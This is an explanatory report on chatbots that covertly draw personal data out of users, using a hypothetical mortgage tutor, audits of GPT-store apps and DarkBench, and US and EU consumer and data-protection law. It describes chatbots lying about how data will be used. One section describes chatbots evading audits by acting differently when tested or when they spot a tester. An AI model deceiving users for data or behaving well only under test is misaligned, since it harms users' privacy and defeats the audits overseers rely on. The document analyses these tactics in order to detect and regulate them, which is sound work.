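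The 35% figure is broad because two-thirds of these items were web addresses, language settings, or fields that could hold a whole message or conversation, not all of which contain personal data. But 654 were email addresses and 779 were passwords. Users had held about 347,000 conversations with GPTs that could send email addresses.

The researchers then compared the items with each GPT's privacy policy. About 15% of GPTs disclosed everything they could send, 43% disclosed part of it, and 38% had no usable policy or one that mentioned none of the relevant data. Most of the 15% seem to have sent nothing personal and so had little to disclose. Of the 398 GPTs listed as requesting an email address, only 13 (3%) disclosed everything.

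The researchers copied three Actions and connected them to their own servers to see what data left a conversation. They typed in details they had chosen and checked what arrived. One Action's creator had asked for the user's original request with any names blanked out, apparently expecting the model or the platform to remove them. Neither did, and GPTs could pass full conversations to their creators. A platform could use the same method to check what a new chatbot sends, but this would not show whether the chatbot had steered the user into revealing the information. The study didn't examine such steering or what creators did with the data afterwards.

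An earlier study, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibited.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested how GPTs behaved rather than how they were set up. They chose GPTs about romance, cybersecurity and academic work because OpenAI had specific rules on romantic companionship, other people's privacy and cheating. GPT-4o read each GPT's description and wrote five direct requests that might lead that GPT to break the relevant rule. A program typed the requests into the ChatGPT website, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Of 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) broke a rule at least once. The rate was 98% for romance, about two-thirds for academic work and 7.4% for cybersecurity.

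The judge's F1 score of 0.975 was measured on only 40 pairs of requests and replies, labelled by one person. An accuracy of 39 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 87%. One bad reply out of five was enough to fail a GPT, so if the judge wrongly failed 2.5% of good replies, about 12% of GPTs that gave only good replies would fail. The rate of wrongly failed replies must have been lower than 2.5% for the cybersecurity GPTs, since only 7.4% of them failed for any reason.

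The researchers had also planned to use indirect requests, such as ones set in a story, but dropped them from the main test because the three researchers who labelled the replies agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Labellers would probably also disagree about covert elicitation, because it depends on making a request look innocent.

The test doesn't measure how many GPTs try to obtain personal data from their users. Its cybersecurity requests were for help violating someone else's privacy, such as by monitoring a person without consent. A GPT that refused every such request would pass, even if it collected an email address from everyone who used it.

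The study provides a precedent for the comparison chatbot. The researchers sent 688 of the sets of requests to plain GPT-4 and got the same verdict 93% of the time. In 34 sets the custom GPT broke a rule and GPT-4 didn't, and in 14 the reverse happened. Most of the violations therefore came from the underlying model. However, some romance GPTs advertised similar chatbots on outside websites, which the plain models did not. An audit for covert elicitation would look for this kind of difference, because the deployer is the most likely source of it.

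The whole evaluation cost $10.06, or just over a cent per GPT, compared with about $1.25 for five minutes of a human reviewer's time. An audit of 20 ten-turn conversations would need 200 messages per chatbot instead of five. At the same prices, it would cost at least 50 cents per chatbot, which a platform could easily afford. For an outsider, time would be a bigger problem than money. When Rodriguez and colleagues built their program, OpenAI limited paid accounts to 50 messages every three hours, so auditing all 782 GPTs this way from one account would take more than a year.

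Longer automated tests exist, but they test for a different problem. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), a simulated user keeps changing its approach to get a chatbot to break a company's rules, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. An audit for covert elicitation needs a more passive user, so that the chatbot can steer the conversation. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* also omits external tools, as does most of *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests reconstructions of organisations' chatbots. Those reconstructions also lack hidden internal policies, and their estimated failure rates depend on which model judges them.

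### What DarkBench measures

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a widely applicable test for dark patterns in language models, but it does not measure elicitation of personal data. It gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own brand, befriending users to keep them, reinforcing their opinions, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and sneaking. Sneaking here means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to summarise or rephrase, which differs from its meaning in AI Watchdog.

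The nearest category in DarkBench is befriending users, which Kran and colleagues found in 77% of conversations. They also cite earlier research in which people disclosed more to humanlike chatbots. A model that scores badly for befriending users and seeming humanlike might therefore be good at the reciprocal strategy, but DarkBench doesn't record whether the model asks the user for anything.

Adding a seventh category to DarkBench would solve only part of the problem. The benchmark takes one reply to each prompt, so it could count unnecessary personal questions but would miss a conversation that drifts towards a private matter. The researchers also couldn't test the private system prompts of chatbot products. The mortgage tutor's goal comes from such a prompt, so the underlying model's DarkBench score would not reveal it.

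### OpenAI's rules and their enforcement

OpenAI's rules already forbid much of what the mortgage company does, at least if its tutor is an app or uses an Action inside ChatGPT. The *App Developer Terms* (2025) allow developers to process personal data only as the user has authorised and after showing a privacy notice. Developers may not collect more than the disclosed purposes reasonably require. They may use the data in a request only to carry out that request or comply with the law, so they could not sell an address that a user gave to receive a guide. The terms also ban deceiving users and hiding what an app does when submitting it.

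OpenAI tells developers who submit plugins, which add functions to its products, to avoid fields that collect data "just in case" and to publish the purposes and recipients of the data they collect. It also requires people who build GPTs to keep the published information about their GPTs accurate, and may remove any GPT without notice.

OpenAI's developer terms cover only apps, connectors and Actions, not a company that uses OpenAI's model on its own website. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to all its services. They prohibit deceiving or manipulating people and compromising their privacy, but contain no specific rule on asking users for contact details. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes more explicit rules from January 2024, which prohibited soliciting sensitive identifiers from users and misrepresenting a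 GPT's purpose.

There is little published evidence of enforcement. OpenAI reserves the right to test and remove apps but accepts no obligation to monitor them. When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI their evidence, it replied five days later and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which was impractical for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store. None of the removals that the researchers describe concerned the collection of users' data, and the creators may have removed some of the GPTs themselves. Google acted faster on voice apps, immediately removing 43 actions that SkillDetective had identified and paying the researchers a reward. Amazon acknowledged the report.

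OpenAI's usage policies may also hinder outside auditors. They prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, although they allow model evaluation and benchmarking within certain limits. Researchers who audit GPTs without permission could therefore lose their accounts. A platform that wants outsiders to find covert chatbots could exempt audits that use invented details and put no real user at risk.

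### Chatbots that behave well during a test

A deployer who expects an audit could submit a tutoring chatbot that doesn't seek personal data, then change its instructions after approval. Developers of voice apps could do something similar because the code was on their own servers. A deployer could also tell the chatbot to wait until the tenth message before seeking personal data, or not to seek it from anyone who seems to be testing the chatbot. The model itself may treat a simulated user differently if the conversation seems artificial.

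Testing after publication deals with the first problem, especially if the platform repeats the audit whenever the system prompt or a connected tool changes. To address the others, testers can use ordinary accounts, vary the length and timing of the conversations, and base the simulated users' questions on real ones. A platform can also compare the audit with its logs, which an outsider can't do. If the tutor offers an emailed guide in 60% of real conversations but only 5% of similar test conversations, the gap is a reason to investigate.

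An audit may still miss a hidden objective. Rodriguez and colleagues treat their violation rate as a minimum because GPTs that passed might still misbehave in longer conversations. A platform has good grounds to act if it finds a chatbot asking for unnecessary data under a false pretext, but passing 20 conversations shows only that a chatbot doesn't usually do this with users like the simulated ones.

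### Services that need contact details

Many legitimate chatbots have to ask for contact details. If a platform failed every chatbot that asked for an email address, it would remove useful services and encourage developers of chatbots that collect data covertly to make their requests less direct.

An audit can avoid this by judging why the chatbot requests the data. The honest mortgage tutor shows its guide in the chat before offering to email a copy, so its transcripts would differ from the covert tutor's even if the user gave both an email address. The emails that follow would differ too. An address given to a courier should receive a delivery notice, and emails to it are suspicious only if they come from an unrelated company.

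Platforms could also require chatbots to request contact details outside the conversation. Google required actions to request a user's name or location through a standard permission request, so SkillDetective could count any action that asked for them in conversation as breaking the rules, and it found 17. A chatbot platform could similarly provide a form that names the recipient and the purpose, and treat requests made in the chat as suspicious. This would be less convenient for honest deployers, and it would not ensure that deployers' disclosures were truthful. Of the 1,369 Alexa skills that collected personal data through Amazon's permission system, 330 still had incomplete privacy policies and 38 had deceptive ones.

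## Consumer-protection and data-protection law

A platform that catches the mortgage tutor can remove it, but a court or regulator can order the company to stop and may be able to fine it. What the company has done wrong depends mainly on what the tutor told the buyer before she typed her address. Suppose the conversation has three versions. In the disclosed version, the tutor tells her that the company will email her the guide and sell her address to mortgage brokers. In the omitted version, it asks where to send the guide and doesn't mention brokers. In the denied version, she asks whether the company will use her address for anything besides sending the guide, and the tutor says no.

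| Law | Disclosed | Omitted | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on deception | Probably lawful | Probably deceptive | Deceptive |
| US ban on unfairness | Probably lawful | Arguably unfair | Arguably unfair |
| EU data-protection law | Lawful if she is free to refuse the sale | Unlawful unless a clear notice appears elsewhere | Unlawful |
| EU ban on unfair commercial practices | Probably lawful | Probably misleading | Misleading |
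| EU ban on manipulative AI | Lawful | Probably outside the ban | Probably outside the ban |

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a chatbot that hid its reason for wanting an email address, so these answers apply general rules to a new situation. The answers on EU data protection follow from settled law, and so do the answers for the denied version, except those on unfairness and manipulative AI. The rest depend more on regulators' guidance, which courts don't have to follow, or on untested arguments.

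### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces it, and users can't sue under it themselves. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out a test for deception that courts have largely adopted:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
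2. The consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

The denied version clearly meets this test. The tutor's answer is false, a reasonable person could believe it, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The buyer also showed that the point mattered to her by asking about it.

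The omitted version is harder because the tutor tells her nothing false. The 1983 statement does cover half-truths, which mislead by leaving out something that would change how people understand the rest. Asking where to send the guide implies that the company wants the address for that purpose. The company could argue that everyone expects some marketing from a free service, but that would better defend sending its own newsletter than selling her address to other businesses.

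The omission is also less certain to be material, since nobody seems to have measured how many users would refuse a tutor that told them about the sale. However, the FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that consumers needed the information. An instruction to hide the sale suggests that the company expected some people to object.

The mortgage company might have mentioned brokers in its privacy policy. Under long-standing FTC guidance, small print that people are unlikely to read doesn't correct a misleading impression. But if the policy disclosed the sale, the FTC would have to build its case on the conversation, because it couldn't use one of its simpler arguments, that a company broke its own written promise. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes a case of that simpler kind,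 in which the FTC alleged that the dating service OkCupid had shared users' photos and locations with an unrelated company, contrary to its privacy policy.

The closest precedent involves web forms. In January 2024, the FTC announced a settlement with Response Tree, a company it accused of using dark patterns to collect people's details on more than 50 websites, including some that offered mortgage refinancing. The company sold the details to telemarketers. A chatbot that used dark patterns to collect personal details would be similar, but a settlement isn't a court ruling, and the Response Tree case also involved illegal sales calls.

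A company that loses a deception case may pay little. The FTC had most often used one legal provision to recover money for consumers in court, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that this provision only allows courts to order a company to stop its conduct. The FTC used the same provision against OkCupid, and the order both sides proposed would impose ten years of restrictions and compliance duties. The FTC can seek fines if a company violates an existing order or certain rules, including those on commercial email and children's data.

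### Unfairness under the FTC Act

Under the FTC Act, a practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. To be unfair, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury.

Substantial injury would be hard to show for one email address, because a few unwanted messages do little harm. However, the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Vekaria and colleagues also found that no opt-out method completely stopped the marketing they received, which would help the FTC because it suggests that the harm is hard to undo.

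The buyer could have avoided the harm only in the version where the tutor discloses the sale, since she can't refuse a sale she doesn't know about. The guide is a benefit, but it doesn't justify the concealment, because the company could have provided it without selling her address.

The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that promised users of its reciprocal chatbot confidentiality and then sold what they told it about their health. In 2023, the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared users' email addresses and health information with advertisers despite promising to keep such information private. The FTC treated that sharing as deceptive and unfair.

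### Californian consent, marketing email and children

Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. The Act defines a dark pattern as a user interface that has the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. State regulations add that the company's intent does not settle whether an interface is a dark pattern, so a regulator could focus on how the tutor affects people. The Act applies only to businesses that are large or deal heavily in personal data, including companies of any size that get at least half their revenue from selling it.

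This rule would affect the mortgage company less than it might seem, because California doesn't generally require consent to collect or sell an adult's data. Instead, the company must tell people, at or before collection, what it is collecting, why, and whether it sells the data, and it must let them opt out of the sale. The omitted version breaks these rules unless the buyer would see a notice elsewhere. Consent matters mainly when a company uses data in a way people wouldn't reasonably expect. If the company claimed the buyer had agreed to such a use, a regulator could answer that the tutor had steered her into it. It is untested whether a chatbot's wording counts as a user interface.

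Federal law on marketing email, the CAN-SPAM Act, does not require consent either. Senders must not use misleading subject lines or sender details. They must include a postal address and a way to opt out, and must honor opt-outs within ten business days. A broker who bought the buyer's address could follow all these rules even if the tutor had lied to get it. European law, by contrast, generally requires consent before a company sends marketing email. A business can advertise its own similar products to existing customers without consent, but that exception wouldn't cover brokers who bought the address.

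Children under 13 have much more protection in the United States. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to services aimed at children and to services whose operators know a user is a child, so a general tutor could become subject to it when a user mentions being ten. Covered services need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data, and the FTC's rule defines collecting to include "requesting, prompting, or encouraging" a child to submit it. That definition would cover many of the tactics in the earlier experiments, including an offer to email a guide.

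The COPPA rule also lets a service take a child's email address without a parent's consent to answer a single request, provided that it uses the address for nothing else, shares it with nobody and then deletes it. A homework tutor could therefore ask for an address to email a reading list. It couldn't keep the address for marketing, even if it told the child, because only a parent can consent to that.

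Breaking these rules can be expensive. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims that it had illegally collected data from children under 13, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*.

### What the FTC and the states have done about chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to answer questions about their products. Some questions concerned how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The orders were part of an inquiry, and the FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

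According to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, the FTC's work on AI now focuses on exaggerated claims about products and on protecting minors. In a case that fits this focus, the FTC (2026) announced in August that Cox Media Group and two other firms had agreed to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The case shows that the agency still pursues false statements about AI and data, but the alleged deception was about what the service could do, rather than why a chatbot was collecting someone's details.

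State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer-protection laws, and in November 2026, 42 of them challenged Character.AI's plan to auction its platform along with users' chats. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats include conversations with characters posing as therapists and doctors, and each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address. Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information, but under the proposed terms the buyer wouldn't have to follow its privacy policies or honour requests to delete data.

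*What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising-technology companies and data brokers could exploit the chats. Neither challenge shows that the chatbots steered users into disclosing personal data. But the dispute shows that a company can collect data under one promise and later try to sell it under different terms.

Some states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists statutes in California, New York and Connecticut, and notes that California's SB 243 lets users sue. SB 243 mainly requires companion chatbots to make clear that they are AI and to respond safely to users at risk of suicide. It doesn't require them to explain why they collect personal data, and a mortgage tutor would probably not count as a companion.

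### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company anywhere in the world that offers its service to people in the EU. The buyer in the example pays in pounds, so she is probably in Britain, which has kept a version of the GDPR with largely the same principles. Unlike the FTC Act, the GDPR regulates the collection and use of personal data directly, so a regulator doesn't have to show that she was misled or harmed.

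Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. When collecting the data, the company must tell the person its identity, its purposes, its legal basis and who will receive the data. The omitted version breaks these rules unless the company provides the information elsewhere. Regulators' guidance allows companies to put details in a longer notice, but advises them to state the purposes, and anything likely to surprise people, at the start. Selling an address that someone gave to receive a guide would surprise many people.

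The company also needs a legal basis for the sale. Consent is one option, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The buyer's agreement to receive a guide can't count as consent to a sale she hasn't heard about.

Even the disclosed version may not produce valid consent. If the company gives the guide only to people who accept the sale, the GDPR requires regulators and courts to take "utmost account" of this when they decide whether consent was freely given. The company doesn't need to sell her address to send her a guide, so its position would be weak. The honest tutor in the earlier example avoids this problem by showing the guide in the chat and asking separately about brokers.

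The company could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in making money. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Dutch tennis association that had passed members' data to sponsors for payment. The court held that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but that the disclosure must be strictly necessary and the members' rights must not outweigh that interest. It also noted that the association could have asked its members first. A company that avoided asking because it expected people to refuse would find this test hard to meet.

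Data minimisation means collecting only what the stated purpose requires. This principle is directly useful against a chatbot that asks for someone's age and job while answering a question that requires neither. It is less useful against the tutor that offers to email a guide, because whether an address is necessary depends on the purpose. Emailing the guide requires an address, but so does a business that sells addresses. Minimisation therefore works best once a regulator has established the purpose. If the purpose is only to deliver the guide, the company has no reason to keep the address afterwards.

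Health data has extra protection, and a company whose chatbot collects it will usually need the user's explicit consent. The user who mentioned blood-pressure tablets in response to a remark about other people's diets did not give that consent. The Court of Justice has also held that data can qualify for this protection even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly, so a company can't avoid the rule by having its chatbot infer a diagnosis from harmless answers.

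Fines for breaking the GDPR's basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can claim compensation if they prove damage, and the Court of Justice has held that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Italy's regulator has already fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million under the GDPR, in a decision that Mills describes as concerned partly with age checks. The decision doesn't settle whether a chatbot may steer a conversation towards personal data.

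Research on tracking may lead to a second set of chatbot cases. Oliveira and colleagues notified European data-protection authorities of the leaks they found. They also found that some trackers start only after a user accepts optional cookies, so the validity of that consent could affect whether the tracking is lawful.

### Unfair commercial practices and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading and aggressive conduct by any business that targets consumers in the EU. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive is a general safety net and applies before, during and after a transaction. A business breaks it by giving false information, leaving out information that consumers need, or hiding its commercial intent when the context doesn't make this clear. The conduct must also be likely to make an average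 consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

In 2015, the Court of Justice held that giving false information to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the business did not intend to mislead. A false answer in one chat could therefore count as one. If the tutor told the buyer that it had no business reason for wanting her address, it might also break an outright ban on creating the false impression that a trader is not acting for business purposes.

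For the omitted version, the main doubt is whether typing an email address counts as a transactional decision. The directive defines the term in terms of buying, paying for and keeping products. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission interprets it broadly and treats failing to tell people that a service will use their data commercially as a possible misleading omission. Italy's highest administrative court took a similar view the same year, when it upheld a fine against Facebook for presenting its service as free without adequately explaining how it made money from users' data. Courts in other countries don't have to follow that ruling, but it involved the same omission as the tutor's.

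The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes two limits on this ban. It applies only to online platforms, which are services that publish their users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. It also excludes practices covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The ban therefore doesn't apply to a company that runs an AI tutor on its own website, and much of what the tutor does would be excluded anyway because those two laws cover it. A store that publishes other companies' chatbots might count as a platform, but it is untested whether its interface would include what those chatbots write.

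### Why one email address may not breach the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
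3. They cause someone to take a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The denied version could meet the first three conditions. The tutor deceives the buyer about what she asked, and she might well have refused if it had told her the truth. But the likely result is marketing she can delete or block, which is hard to call significant harm.

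The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on the ban recognise physical, psychological and financial harm. They suggest considering the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A regulator could argue that harm from 100,000 collected addresses adds up, because the ban covers harm to groups and the Act's introductory text mentions harm that builds up over time. The company would answer that many small annoyances still don't significantly harm anyone. No ruling appears to have settled the point.

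The company's buyers could make the harm more serious. Someone who knows a home buyer's address and when she plans to purchase could pose as her solicitor and ask her to transfer the deposit. Losing a deposit would clearly be significant, but the regulator would have to show that the tutor's deception was reasonably likely to lead to fraud. The fourth condition would be easier to meet if a chatbot drew out someone's suicidal thoughts and passed them to an advertiser.

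The AI Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require the deployer to explain the chatbot's goal. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says that chatbots and customer-service assistants face minimal obligations under the Act in most cases.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions on it. The Act would apply 12 months after it came into force. Goodwin predicted in 2025 that it could come into force by late 2027, in which case it would apply to businesses by late 2028.

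Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. It would therefore cover a tutor on the company's own website. The company could argue that the ban concerns buttons and layouts rather than what a chatbot writes. But the proposed ban also covers how a business operates its interface, and a regulator could argue that this includes writing the system prompt.

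The proposal would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* gives examples, including making consumers think the highlighted option is their only one. A tutor that mentions only email comes close to this. The Commission could later add patterns without new legislation, so it could respond if covert elicitation became common.

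Two other changes could help in a case about personal data. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal explicitly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. This doesn't directly answer whether giving an email address is one, but it supports the broad reading. They also point out that the proposal recognises vulnerability that comes from someone's circumstances as well as from age or disability. The wording is narrow, though. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes it as requiring a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, but being new to mortgages probably wouldn't.

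The proposal's specific rules on AI would not apply to the tutor because they cover agents that make contracts for consumers. Consumers would choose whether to approve every contract, only some, or none. A separate article would require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. That might apply to a companion chatbot, but switching off those features wouldn't reveal why it collects a user's phone number.

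The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect several countries. National authorities currently enforce these rules.

### Who is responsible

The deployer is the easiest party to hold responsible. It decided to collect the address and chose what to use it for, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR, with the main duties to the user. It is also the business dealing with her under consumer law.

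A deployer might say that the model denied the sale on its own initiative. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discounted fare, suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this defence in 2024. The decision doesn't bind courts in the United States or the EU, but deception law in both places leads to the same result because it doesn't depend on intent.

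If a platform that hosts the tutor handles users' data only on the deployer's instructions, it is a "processor" under the GDPR and has fewer duties than a controller. It becomes a controller for any processing it does for its own purposes, such as training a model on the chats. EU law protects hosts from liability for other people's illegal content until they know about it. But in December 2025, the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace was a controller of personal data in its users' advertisements and couldn't use that protection to avoid its GDPR duties. Someone could argue that a chatbot store has similar responsibilities, although the comparison is imperfect because the marketplace published the data to everyone, while the store passes it to one company.

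In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often protects online services from liability for information that others provide. Whether it covers chatbot-generated text is unresolved. It would be least likely to protect a deployer that wrote the deceptive instructions.

The company that made the model is harder to hold responsible if it didn't know what the deployer was doing. In the United States, the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing tool, helps clarify this. The FTC accused Rytr of giving users the means to write deceptive reviews and of running an unfair service that could produce many reviews regardless of accuracy (Holland & Knight, 2026). Rytr accepted an order that barred it from offering a review-writing service.

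In December 2025, the FTC set that order aside. According to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, the FTC concluded that the complaint had relied largely on the possibility that customers would misuse the tool, and had not adequately alleged that Rytr itself had acted unfairly or deceptively. By the same reasoning, the FTC would be unlikely to pursue a provider just because its model can follow an instruction to collect email addresses. A provider that had received evidence of misuse by a particular deployer and kept serving that deployer would be in a weaker position, although the Rytr decision doesn't address that situation. The decision reflects the FTC's current policy, which a later commission could change.

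### Proving what the company intended

Intent can affect the penalty even where a regulator doesn't have to prove it. When regulators set a fine under the GDPR, for example, they must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. Evidence of a plan also makes it harder for the company to blame the model.

The system prompt is the best evidence. If it instructs the tutor to get an email address and deny any other use, there is little to dispute. An instruction to "offer to email a guide" is ambiguous, because an honest company might write the same thing. Earlier versions of the prompt could help, especially if the company had deleted a sentence that disclosed the sale. The company's records of testing different wordings could also help, if it kept the wording that hid the purpose because that wording collected more addresses.

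A regulator could use the tutor's logs to check whether it offered the guide only by email, and what it told people who asked about their data. If it denied the sale to hundreds of users but the prompt contained no such instruction, the company may not have planned the lie, but it probably should have noticed it. Logs can also help the defence by showing that the tutor usually disclosed the purpose and failed to in only a few chats.

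Later use of the data shows what the company gained from it. If the company signed a contract with brokers before launching the tutor, that would be strong evidence that selling the data was the purpose from the start. A sale two years later might reflect a change of plan, as the proposed Character.AI auction may. The GDPR still restricts such a sale, because the company can't reuse data in ways incompatible with the original purpose. The company must also be able to demonstrate that it has followed the GDPR's basic principles, which is difficult if it has no record of why it collected an address.

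In the EU, a user can also ask the company for a copy of her data. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that she is generally entitled to know the actual recipients, not just that they are "selected partners". If the answer names mortgage brokers, she has evidence of the sale without questioning the tutor. A dishonest company might leave them out, but regulators can demand internal records. In the United States, the FTC can demand documents before filing a case.

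### Whether existing law is enough

The case for relying on existing law is that its broad wording already covers most of what the tutor does. A lie about how personal data is used is deceptive whether it appears in a chat or on a form. The FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that its mandate over unfair or deceptive practices is broad. A rule written for chatbots could also become outdated quickly, or encourage companies to use tactics it does not mention.

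In a related argument, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, says the EU's Digital Fairness Act should strengthen enforcement of existing law (Peters, 2026, *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*). The association has an interest in this position because its members would have to follow any new rules, but the GDPR does already prohibit the omitted version. A second prohibition would not help a regulator that doesn't know the tutor exists.

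Supporters of specific rules reply that broad laws haven't prevented manipulation. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) accepts that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design, but argues that having to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments has weakened enforcement. A list of banned practices would give companies and regulators a clearer rule. In its *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026), the Council of the European Union also recognises a need to address gaps in regulation, including in enforcement.

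BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, wants businesses to do more than avoid a list of unfair practices. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for fairness "by design and by default" and estimates that unfair digital practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including lost time. Neither figure isolates chatbots, so they support action on digital practices in general but show little about how much covert elicitation costs.

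The case for a specific rule is stronger in the United States, where the omitted version depends on a contestable argument about half-truths and the FTC often can't fine a company for a first offence. Utah already has a narrow rule, which since 2025 has generally prohibited companies that offer mental-health chatbots from selling or sharing users' health information and what they type. The sale itself is the offence, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot misled anyone. But the law covers only mental-health chatbots, so it wouldn't protect the mortgage buyer.

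EU law already prohibits hiding the sale, so new rules there would help more if they made hidden purposes easier to find. Jiang and colleagues suggest a register of commercial goals, which might do this. A deployer could lie in the register, but the false entry would be evidence that a regulator could compare with the system prompt. Registration would also burden the many honest companies. Limiting it to companies that sell or share personal data would reduce that burden and still cover the mortgage tutor.
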